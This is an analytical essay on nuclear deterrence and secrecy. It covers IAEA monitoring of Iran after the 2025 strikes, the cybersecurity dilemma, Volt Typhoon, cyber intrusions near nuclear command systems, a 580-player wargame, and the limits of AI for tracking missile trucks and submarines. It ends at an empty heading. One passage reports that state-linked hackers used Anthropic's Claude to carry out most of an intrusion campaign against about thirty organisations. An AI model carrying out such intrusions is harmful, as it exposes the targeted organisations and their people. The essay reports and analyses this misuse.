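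The campaign only partly disarmed Iran, yet by 29 June the American share had cost an estimated $33.4 billion, two-thirds of it for munitions.

### The inspectors and the missing uranium

Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, visited Iranian facilities almost every day. They calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. The inspectors withdrew after the strikes and have not returned to the bombed sites. The agency can no longer verify the location of this uranium or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

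Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still nearby, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

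Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out that both wars followed IAEA findings about Iran's programme. The dispute sharpened in November 2026, when the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering" for Washington. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

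That reply addresses only the leaks. Even if no inspector ever passed a secret to Israel, the agency's reports showed every government how much uranium Iran had, and its findings helped make a case for attacking. But Israel and the United States also had many sources of their own. Mossad discovered the secret plant near Natanz in 2000, and its agents collected dust there on specially made shoes. In 2018 Israeli-trained agents stole half a ton of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Western intelligence found Fordo before inspectors saw it. Inspection probably added to Iran's exposure, but Israel would have known about the main sites without it.

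Iran now argues that it has no legal duty to accept full monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack it. It has let inspectors into its Bushehr power plant but refuses to return to regular monitoring. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Grossi has asked for gradual steps, which he thinks could help lead to a wider agreement.

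The strikes therefore deprived the attackers of some of the knowledge they had relied on and made it harder to judge what the strikes had achieved. In different documents, the American government has said that the June 2025 strikes "significantly degraded" or "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and no inspector has been able to check.

Refusing inspection gives Iran some of the advantages of hiding missiles. But hidden uranium is a much weaker deterrent than a hidden nuclear missile, because Iran would first have to enrich the uranium further and build a weapon, while an attacker has to fear a missile as soon as its strike misses. American intelligence agencies judged through 2025 that Iran had not restarted a weapons programme, and Grossi said in March 2026 that his agency had no evidence of a structured one. Nobody could verify the stockpile for months, and this uncertainty did not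 stop the United States and Israel from attacking again. It may have encouraged them, since a government that fears a future bomb can treat missing uranium as a reason to strike before the bomb exists.

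## Network intrusions read as preparation for attack

Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years before it used them to help kill Khamenei. If Iranian technicians had found the intrusion early, they would have known someone was watching, but not whether the intruder wanted information, planned sabotage or was choosing targets for an air strike. Any government that finds a rival inside its networks faces the same uncertainty, and in a crisis it may have only hours to decide what the rival intends.

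### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argues that two states that mean each other no harm but distrust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. Each intrusion makes the targeted state less secure.

His argument starts with the time an attack takes to prepare. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of the book, lists some of the stages: the attacker chooses a target, develops its tools, gets authorization, enters the network and sets up a channel for sending commands. The preparation can take months or years. A state that wants to be able to shut down a rival's radar in a war therefore has to break in during peacetime and stay hidden.

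A state with no plans to attack also has reasons to break in. If it watches the rival's hackers from inside their networks, it can see which tools they are building and better protect its own networks. But the same access can often be used for sabotage, since an intruder who can read the files on a control computer may also be able to change them. Even if the victim proves that a piece of malware can only spy, the intruder could use the same flaw to install something more harmful until technicians find and close that flaw.

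The older "security dilemma", which John Herz described in the 1950s and Robert Jervis developed in the 1970s, concerns ordinary weapons. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motives, and they arm in turn. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking was easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. A state can build tanks or forts on its own territory, but in Buchanan's version the defensive measure is itself an intrusion into the rival's systems.

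In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), reviewer Rebecca Slayton questions the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Breaking into an isolated network in a hostile country is much harder than breaking into one connected to the internet. She also points out that states intrude for many purposes besides protecting their own networks. For example, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus to delay an Iranian bomb. Buchanan replies that the dilemma only requires policymakers to believe that attackers have the advantage, and he cites American leaders and Chinese military doctrine as evidence that many do.

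Because states have to break into networks long before any attack, an intrusion is weak evidence of when an attack might come. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival will attack this month. It expects a 90% chance of finding the rival in its networks if an attack is coming, and a 60% chance if the rival only wants the option for some future war. Finding an intruder should then raise its estimate of an attack only to about 7%. If a rival with no immediate plans would be there just 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 49%. These invented numbers show why a government can stay calm about intrusions it regards as routine but may panic if it thinks they are exceptional.

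### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft announced that Volt Typhoon, its name for a group of hackers backed by the Chinese state, had entered the networks of critical infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam is a Pacific island with air and naval bases that American forces would probably use in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI said in a joint advisory that the group had compromised organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

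The hackers left very little malware to find. They typically got in through flaws in devices connected to the internet, stole administrators' passwords, and then used the tools already on the victims' computers, a method called "living off the land". They also sent their traffic through hundreds of outdated home and office routers in the United States, which made it look local. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed the group's software from those routers.

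The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. They argued that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. A local water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government, and the hackers had looked for ways to get from office computers to the equipment that controls physical machinery. The security company Dragos later described how a group it links to Volt Typhoon broke into a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The intruders stayed for more than 300 days and took information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

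The view that the intrusions were preparation for attack is an inference from where the hackers went and what they took, because the agencies published no Chinese order to attack and no destructive program. Stealing a grid's layout is also espionage, though the layout is mostly useful to a saboteur. The evidence that China wanted the option of sabotage is fairly strong, but the hackers spent five years inside some networks without disrupting them, which suggests the option was for a future war. Buchanan would expect a state to behave this way even if it had no date in mind for an attack.

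China denied responsibility. Its foreign ministry called the 2023 accusation disinformation, and in 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang. But in April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the American officials there took them as an admission and a warning. If they were right, China was trying to gain some leverage from access that the United States had already exposed.

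In July 2025 Kristina Walter, an NSA official, said the campaign had failed, because China had wanted to stay in the networks unnoticed for a long time and had not managed to. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because hackers who use real passwords and ordinary software are hard to tell from employees. A lack of new discoveries could mean that the hackers have gone or that they are hiding better.

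The United States has reportedly prepared similar attacks. In 2016 The New York Times described an American plan, Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. American personnel placed implants in Iranian networks to prepare for it. In 2019 the newspaper reported that the United States had put potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to Moscow, whose hackers had broken into the networks of American energy companies. Both reports relied heavily on anonymous officials, and President Trump called the second untrue. If the reports are accurate, American officials did in Russia and Iran roughly what they accuse China of doing in the United States, and regarded it as deterrence or prudent planning. Russian or Iranian technicians who found the code would have had as much reason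 to see it as preparation for an attack as American officials have when they find Chinese code.

### Intrusions near nuclear command systems

An intruder is more dangerous in the computers and radio links that warn of an attack and carry launch orders than in a water company's network. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), the nuclear policy scholar James Acton explains how a state could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces, for example by mistaking espionage for sabotage. A rival has a purely defensive reason to spy on these networks, because they may show whether a launch is coming. Network spying can also provide continuous coverage, which no practical fleet of high-resolution satellites could.

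But a state may find an intruder in the network that tracks its missile trucks. It then knows that at least one of its defences has failed, and it may fear that the intruder already has the trucks' positions. Camouflage gives no such sign when it fails. In the earlier table's terms, the discovery moves the state from exposed and unaware to exposed and aware. Acton suggests that states could limit the damage from such intrusions by not recording where their launchers go. American headquarters already operate without knowing the exact positions of missile submarines on patrol.

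Acton also writes about entanglement, which occurs when the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States uses some of its early-warning and communications systems for both, and Russia and China may do so too. A state that hacked these systems only to win a conventional battle could therefore unintentionally damage its enemy's nuclear warning systems. If Russia interfered with an American early-warning network during a war in Europe to protect its conventional missiles, Washington might conclude that Moscow wanted to blind American missile defences before a nuclear strike. American policy at the time of Acton's essay explicitly allowed a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

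Separating nuclear from conventional networks would help but is difficult. Malware can spread further than its designers intended, and they cannot fully test it without the victim's real network. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and that a very large number of non-nuclear sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which creates another link between the two kinds of network.

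A government may suspect an attack even when it has found no intruder. A successful cyberattack on launch communications might stay hidden until someone tried to send an order, so a lack of warning signs is not very reassuring. An ordinary fault in an old computer could then look like sabotage, and its technicians would have a motive to blame an enemy. Acton reports that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into their command systems. Russian experts disagree among themselves, with some calling command systems too isolated to hack and at least one describing cyber weapons as probably the most dangerous new threat.

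He thinks a cyberattack could in practice be at best a "pause button" on a rival's nuclear forces, because most states have several ways to send an order and could find others given time. A pause could still help an attacker that planned to bomb the launchers while their crews waited for instructions.

### An advantage the attacker cannot reveal

A state can usually display its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, but a hacker who proves that access exists gives the victim a chance to remove it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Secret access is therefore much more useful for fighting than for making threats. The United States kept its tracking of Soviet submarines secret during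 the Cold War for the same reason, but the Soviet navy needed new submarines to evade tracking, whereas a software fix can take days.

A secret intrusion can lead to a war that the victim would have avoided if it had known about the intrusion. Suppose that, in the leader's formula, the damage from retaliation is 1,000 and the other losses from striking are 10. If the leader has only a 10% chance of preventing retaliation, it will not strike for a prize worth less than 9,100. If its hackers then secretly gain access to the lagging state's launch communications and raise that chance to 90%, the necessary prize falls to about 122. If the disputed island is worth 500 to the leader, the leader now gains by striking, but the lagging state still thinks itself safe and refuses to give up the island. The leader cannot explain the danger to the lagging state without losing its access to the communications.

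Being exposed without knowing it is therefore worse than it first appeared, because the lagging state may take risks in a crisis while relying on a deterrent that no longer works. For this reason, Gartzke and Lindsay think a hidden attack on nuclear command is more dangerous than one the victim discovers. A victim that discovers the attack might fire out of fear, but it might also decide to compromise.

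Their examples are mostly American. The alleged Canopy Wing programme against Soviet command systems reportedly included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. They infer that the United States would have used such methods only alongside a strike on the weapons themselves, because a blinded enemy would soon recover and then expect an attack. The attacker would have only one chance, as Israel had with its pagers, and would feel pressure to use it before the enemy fixed the vulnerability.

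In *Digital Strangelove*, Lindsay accepts that a government might reasonably want such options in case deterrence fails. But the secrecy that protects them makes it harder for officials to coordinate. A diplomat bargaining over the island might not know that the military had just acquired a reason to strike.

### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people react to this kind of access by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. It was played at eleven locations, including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and about one in six was a nuclear expert. Some were students, and others had worked in government, the armed forces or industry.

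Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising there and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and told some that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them. Both descriptions gave a high probability of success but left it unclear how long the effect would last.

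| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none given | none given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none given | none given | 0% |

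No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Teams that knew they were vulnerable but had no exploit were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Among their players, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

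The exploit encouraged more ambitious plans. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four did not use it. The exploit was so attractive that just over 30% of the teams that had not received one wrote it into their plans anyway. The researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

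The experiment therefore supports the part of the main argument in which the leader is tempted to strike, but gives almost no support to the part in which the lagging state fires early for fear of losing its weapons. Vulnerable teams did sometimes delegate launch authority or automate retaliation, which could cause a war by accident. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told junior commanders to retaliate if the neighbour either used nuclear weapons or successfully attacked the team's command system. That order could have led them to launch in response to a cyberattack meant only to delay a launch.

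These results have several limitations. If the teams were split about evenly between the four conditions, the 21% that used nuclear weapons were only about six teams. Teams faced no live opponent and made only one move in each scenario. The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, which may have exaggerated the temptation to use it. The two states were also equal apart from their cyber access, whereas a real lagging state might have fewer weapons and more reason to worry about them.

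The kind of vulnerability also matters. A team that fears its launch orders won't get through may see little point in giving them, but a commander who thinks the enemy has found his missile truck can still fire his missile. The restraint of teams with vulnerable communications is therefore only weak evidence that a state with vulnerable launchers would also wait.

### AI and the scale of intrusions

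In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's output sometimes listed stolen passwords that did not work. But a state that can leave most of the work to AI can try many more targets with the same staff, and its victims will find more intrusions whose purpose they have to guess.

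AI could make those intruders harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and its code, and intruders who use a model to write new code for every victim leave fewer of these clues. But Anthropic traced the 2025 campaign because it could see how the hackers were using its model. If a state ran its own model, no outside company would have that record.

AI systems acting without close supervision also make intrusions more likely to spread by accident. An agent sent to map an enemy's fuel deliveries might follow a connection into a network that serves nuclear forces without being ordered to. Some intrusions into nuclear networks could also be deliberate, since Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might help a state hack the systems its rivals use to track and communicate with their own submarines.

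The leader's own AI may also be a target. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised nodes for processing information or giving commands make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma, she discussed how surveillance networks are becoming more entangled with AI. A leader that combined all its satellite images and intercepted signals in one system might see its rival's forces very clearly, but that system would be an obvious target. The lagging state could try to blind the leader instead of firing its missiles, though the leader might take the attempt for the start of a war.

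Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was all but certain. Leaders might then rely on a warning without knowing that AI had helped produce it, and a hacker who corrupted the AI could influence them without accessing the nuclear network.

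### States have mostly shown restraint

States have broken into each other's networks for decades without starting a war. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, notes that governments hit by disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns have done nothing, imposed sanctions or replied covertly. The American response to Volt Typhoon fits this pattern. Officials said publicly that China was preparing to sabotage American infrastructure, and their known response was to clean the routers, warn the victims and complain to Beijing. Schneider and colleagues cite case studies, experiments and other wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent.

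Lindsay thinks restraint is partly a choice, because states use hacking to compete when both sides want to avoid something worse. An intruder collecting good intelligence also has a reason to avoid sabotage, since a failed attack would reveal the access and end the spying. Nina Kollars notes in the same roundtable that the victim's government may hesitate to retaliate if the hackers might be criminals or freelancers.

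In his January 2018 reply, Buchanan agreed that no state had ever answered a cyberattack with a physical strike. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Buchanan worries about an intrusion discovered during a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it found hackers in its military networks. According to the White House official Richard Clarke, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were young people, mostly teenagers, from the United States, Canada and Israel.

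The mistake did not cause a war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the intruders had not reached any nuclear command system. Lindsay argues that even in a more serious crisis, a state that discovered it was badly compromised might prefer to make concessions, since it would have just learned it was likely to lose a war. The cautious players in the 2023 wargame give his argument some support. But real governments have had very little experience of finding a rival in their launch communications while both sides' missiles were on alert, so their restraint over stolen files and infected routers is better evidence of how they would act in peacetime than in such a crisis.

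## Finding mobile missiles and submarines with AI

A leading state can search for its rival's missile trucks and missile submarines directly, using satellites, drones and underwater microphones, instead of hacking the network that records where the trucks are. To destroy one, it has to detect an object, identify it as a weapon, and track it until the attack arrives. AI helps most with identification, because a trained program can sort images and sounds far faster than people can. It helps less with tracking, which also depends on how often sensors can observe the target, and it cannot make existing missiles fly faster.

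### Where the claim comes from

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that hidden weapons are becoming visible. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that accurate missiles were making hardened silos less safe and that better remote sensing was making concealment less effective. They calculated that an American submarine-launched missile had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. Their case on concealment was less direct because it relied on what radar satellites and drones should be able to detect, with North Korea's roads as the main example.

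Missile accuracy also affects how willing a leader is to strike. Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press to argue that if missiles landed within metres of their targets, an attacker could use very small warheads that produce little or no fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that until quite recently nobody could reliably track targets that survive by moving or hiding, but that AI combined with phone hacks, computer vision, drones and sensors in space can now track and destroy them. His examples include leaders, aircraft carriers, submarines and many missiles. He compares the method to the phone apps that American car insurers give customers a discount for using. The app records a driver's speed and routes, and the insurer can tell from the pattern whether the owner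 or a teenage child is driving.

There is much better evidence that AI-assisted tracking works against people than against weapons. Before Khamenei was killed, his guards gave off data every day through their phones and parked cars. Missile crews can leave their phones in barracks, and a submerged submarine gives off very little data. Many of Iran's missiles also survived the war in which he was killed.

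### The search for a missile truck

Let v be the speed of a missile truck and t the time between the attacker's last sighting of it and the arrival of a warhead. If the truck can drive in any direction, it will be somewhere inside a circle of radius vt. If a warhead destroys any truck within a distance r, the attacker needs at least this many warheads to be sure of hitting it:

N = (vt / r)²

The actual number of warheads is at least a fifth higher, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. The number grows with the square of the time, so halving the time cuts it by three-quarters.

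Suppose one of the sixty trucks in the island dispute drives at 40 km an hour, and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 km.

| The attacker's equipment | Time from sighting to impact | Area to cover | Warheads for one truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pass every 30 minutes, an hour of human analysis, 30-minute missile flight | 2 hours | 20,100 sq km | about 710 |
| The same, with AI analysis in seconds | 1 hour | 5,030 sq km | about 180 |
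| AI analysis and a pass every 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 1,710 sq km | about 60 |
| The same, with a 10-minute missile flight | 15 minutes | 314 sq km | about 11 |

AI analysis alone cuts the number of warheads needed per truck by more than 500, but the attack remains impossible. The other reductions require more satellites and missiles launched from closer to the trucks. According to Pimpale, a ten-minute flight is feasible if a submarine fires on a low trajectory at a target up to 2,000 km away, but much of China and Russia is farther than that from any sea where an American submarine could safely wait. Even with all these advantages, the attacker would need about 670 warheads for the sixty trucks. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each.

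A launcher carrying a large missile needs firm ground and strong bridges, so an attacker can limit its search to suitable roads, which considerably improves its chances. If each 100 square kilometres contains only 5 km of suitable road, the circle in the last row holds about 16 km of it, and three warheads could cover that. An attacker with fast sensors and nearby missiles would then need about 180 warheads for all sixty trucks, a number the United States could easily supply. A small country with few good roads, such as North Korea, is therefore much easier to search than Russia or China.

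An attacker who could watch a truck without interruption and steer a weapon onto it would need only one weapon. Aircraft and drones can do this if they survive over the rival's territory. A ballistic missile's warhead normally follows a path fixed soon after launch, so it can't follow a truck that moves during the flight. The truck is also hard to find again after any gap in the watching, such as when it enters a tunnel or drives behind a mountain.

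Identification can go wrong even when the sensors work. Suppose the leading state's AI checks 200,000 lorries and sheds, correctly marks 57 of the 60 missile trucks, and wrongly marks one in every thousand of the other objects. It would mark about 257 objects, and only 22% of them would be missile trucks. A second check with independent errors would remove almost all the false marks, but it would also drop about three of the real trucks. A stricter test means fewer wasted warheads but more missed missiles. AI can improve this trade-off but not remove it, and decoys would make it worse because they are built to look like missile trucks.

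Satellites in low orbit spend only a few minutes over any one place. If each could see the ground within 1,000 km of the point below it, keeping the whole Earth in view would take at least 162 satellites, and more in practice because their circles of coverage would overlap. At any moment, most of them would be over oceans or other countries. A radar also cannot examine everything in view at once, and radar that detects moving vehicles loses a truck when it parks. Thomas MacDonald, who has modelled radar satellites against mobile launchers, treats this as a tracking problem, in which the attacker has to follow each launcher from one observation to the next, so one clear image of every launcher would not be enough. The outcome in such a model depends heavily on how the launcher crews respond.

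Much of this search is unnecessary if the attack comes early. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime, so an attacker has to track them only once the defender is on alert. A leading state that was confident of hitting launchers in garrisons but not on forest roads would have a reason to strike in the first hours of a crisis, before the launchers moved. Better tracking of launchers in the field would reduce the pressure to strike early, because the state could still hit them after they moved.

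### Submarines and the limits of sonar

Radar and other radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so submarine hunters depend mainly on sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, so it has time to avoid the hunter.

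*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades, which assumes that sensing research continues at roughly its present pace.

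Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better software has limits in finding submarines. A sonar network searching a large area must classify sounds as a submarine or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If the program is too sensitive, false alarms overwhelm its users, and if it is not sensitive enough, it misses quiet submarines. Hunters can reduce both errors by listening for longer or using a longer line of microphones, but the sea distorts sound in ways that limit both methods. Stefanick thinks new signal processing is unlikely to make up for submarines getting quieter. The 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic suggests that they are already hard to detect even at close range.

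A moving submarine can also slip into water that a hunter has already searched. In the simplest model, in which the submarine moves at random and doesn't know about the hunter, the chance of having found it after time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time an exhaustive search of the area would take. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three times T, and 99% takes more than four times as long.

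Suppose ten hunters each detect submarines within 10 km and move at 20 km an hour. They cover 96,000 square kilometres a day. In a sea of 1.5 million square kilometres, about the size of the Sea of Okhotsk, T (the sea's area divided by the area covered per day) is 16 days, and a 95% chance of finding a given submarine takes 47 days. If AI extended the sonar's range by a fifth, this would fall to 39 days, and if it doubled the range, to 23. At the original range, a 95% chance of finding all six submarines in that sea would take about 75 days, and the hunters would have to keep track of each submarine they found until they had found the rest. American submarines can spread over a much larger area. If they used 20 million square kilometres of ocean, the same ten hunters would need about 20 months for a 95% chance of finding a given one.

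These searches start with no information about where the submarine is, so they understate the hunter's chances. An attack submarine can skip the search by waiting outside a port and following a missile submarine when it leaves. American crews did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, but their boats were much quieter than the Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. He cites a senior American general who said in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier, but a retired US naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that even they were not loud enough to find with high certainty at the start of a crisis.

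To track several submarines at once, a computer has to decide which faint contacts belong to the same submarine, and it can join false contacts into convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. According to Stefanick, a tracking system can fail above a certain density of false alarms even with unlimited computing power. More AI does not help at that point, and the hunters need better sensors, more frequent contacts or a quieter sea.

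Sharing raw recordings from many sensors would help to find weak signals, but underwater links carry little data. AI on board each sensor could reduce its recordings to a short message, but the message would leave out some detail that other sensors could have used. Bruce Jones and David Victor's *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, 2026) concludes that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor argue that physics sharply limits underwater "kill webs", networks that pass targets from sensors to weapons, and that stealth will therefore matter more than connectivity.

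Climate change may alter sonar ranges as much as a modest improvement in software would. In *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues modelled how sound would travel through warmer and less salty seas, and found that detection ranges would shrink in much of the North Atlantic and parts of the western Pacific but grow in the Sea of Japan. Climate change could therefore offset AI's gains in submarine detection in some waters and add to them in others.

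### Satellites and drones over the sea

Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines from space. He proposes one constellation of radar satellites to detect the surface wakes of moving submarines, and another that would shine lasers into the water and could detect even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Stefanick agrees that radar can sometimes detect surface effects, but he found no evidence that it works reliably against missile submarines, which patrol slowly and at great depth. He also found no demonstrated sensor of any kind that could track them from space.

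Laser light weakens quickly in water. If each metre absorbed or scattered 5% of the light, about one part in 800 million would survive the 400-metre round trip to a submarine at a depth of 200 metres. At 10% per metre, which is closer to murky coastal water, one part in two billion billion would survive. AI could extract more information from a weak reflection, but it couldn't find a submarine this way if no light came back. Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines near their own coasts, where the water tends to be murkier.

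Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional positions, and would leave continuous tracking to underwater drones. A drone following a submarine has to be quiet, at least as fast as its target and able to run for weeks, and Stefanick doubts that any will manage this in the next decade or two. Several drones could take turns, but they would have to communicate, which could give them away. Jones says in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) that crossing the Atlantic or Pacific alone uses up much of a drone's space, energy and computing power. AI can solve part of the communication problem by helping drones navigate without instructions, but it doesn't solve the shortage of energy.

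The defender can use the same technology near its own coast. Suppose an American attack submarine near the Russian coast would take an average of 20 days to find its target, while Russian seabed sensors would take an average of five days to find the American submarine. If both searches are random, the Russian sensors succeed first 80% of the time. Doubling the number of sensors raises this to 89%. A missile submarine that doesn't know whether it is being followed can also deliberately pass over the sensors to expose any follower, a manoeuvre that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years.

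He assumes that both sides improve their technology in parallel. A state with a large lead in AI might build sensors and drones that its rival could not match, though the rival would keep the advantages of short distances, friendly ports and control of the air.

### China's claims about a transparent ocean

China says it is making progress on the same problem. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared sea and air tracks in real time during a joint exercise near Vladivostok. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide. Graham and Singer see the exercise as an early demonstration of a mature, automated network.

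Sharing tracks is an achievement, but finding an American submarine that is trying to hide is harder, and nobody has publicly shown that China can do it. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission in February that China was part-way through an expansion of undersea power designed to undermine American superiority, and "part-way" seems accurate. China has also displayed two very large underwater drones, but Jones said there was no real way to know whether the models on show were operational or meant to mislead. He was more impressed by China's large surveys of the Pacific seabed, because a navy needs seabed maps to predict how sound will travel.

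Such claims might affect the United States even if they were false. Shanahan warns that a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if a rival's AI reliably located its missile submarines. American commanders have some protection against a bluff, because submarine crews would probably notice if Chinese ships and aircraft kept appearing above them.

### If research went ten times faster

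The forecasts by Sanchez and Stefanick would be much less reliable if AI greatly accelerated research. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old pace. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers expected by the end of its service life.

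This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the paper gives no argument that undersea sensing in particular would speed up tenfold. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) offers some evidence from other fields. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold would have taken until the 2070s. Generous, Cook and Pruet also list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that AI agents could attack cheaply by testing thousands of ideas. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they don't independently support each other.

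AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures, which researchers could also use to check its answers. A navy has many recordings of its own submarines but far fewer of a rival's newest ones at patrol speed, and a program trained on its own submarines may not recognise the rival's. Researchers can test a new sonar algorithm overnight on old recordings, but they have to take a new sensor to sea to test it.

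A sudden advance would therefore matter most where sensors already record a signal that nobody has been able to extract. If decades of seabed recordings contained a faint pattern that gave submarines away, AI might find it in weeks, and the leader could use it at once with microphones already in place. This is the most plausible route to a surprise, because Sanchez finds that passive sonar is the one area where AI helps. On land, AI might similarly find missiles in satellite images that analysts have never had time to examine. If the signal is missing from the recordings, faster research can only help design a new sensor, which somebody still has to build and install.

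A lagging state would have trouble responding in time to a rival's software advance. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Defence planners assume that scientific advances will not make such systems obsolete while they are in service. If a lagging state's submarines suddenly became audible, it could change where and how they patrolled within days, but it could not quickly make them quieter.

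### Outspending the defender

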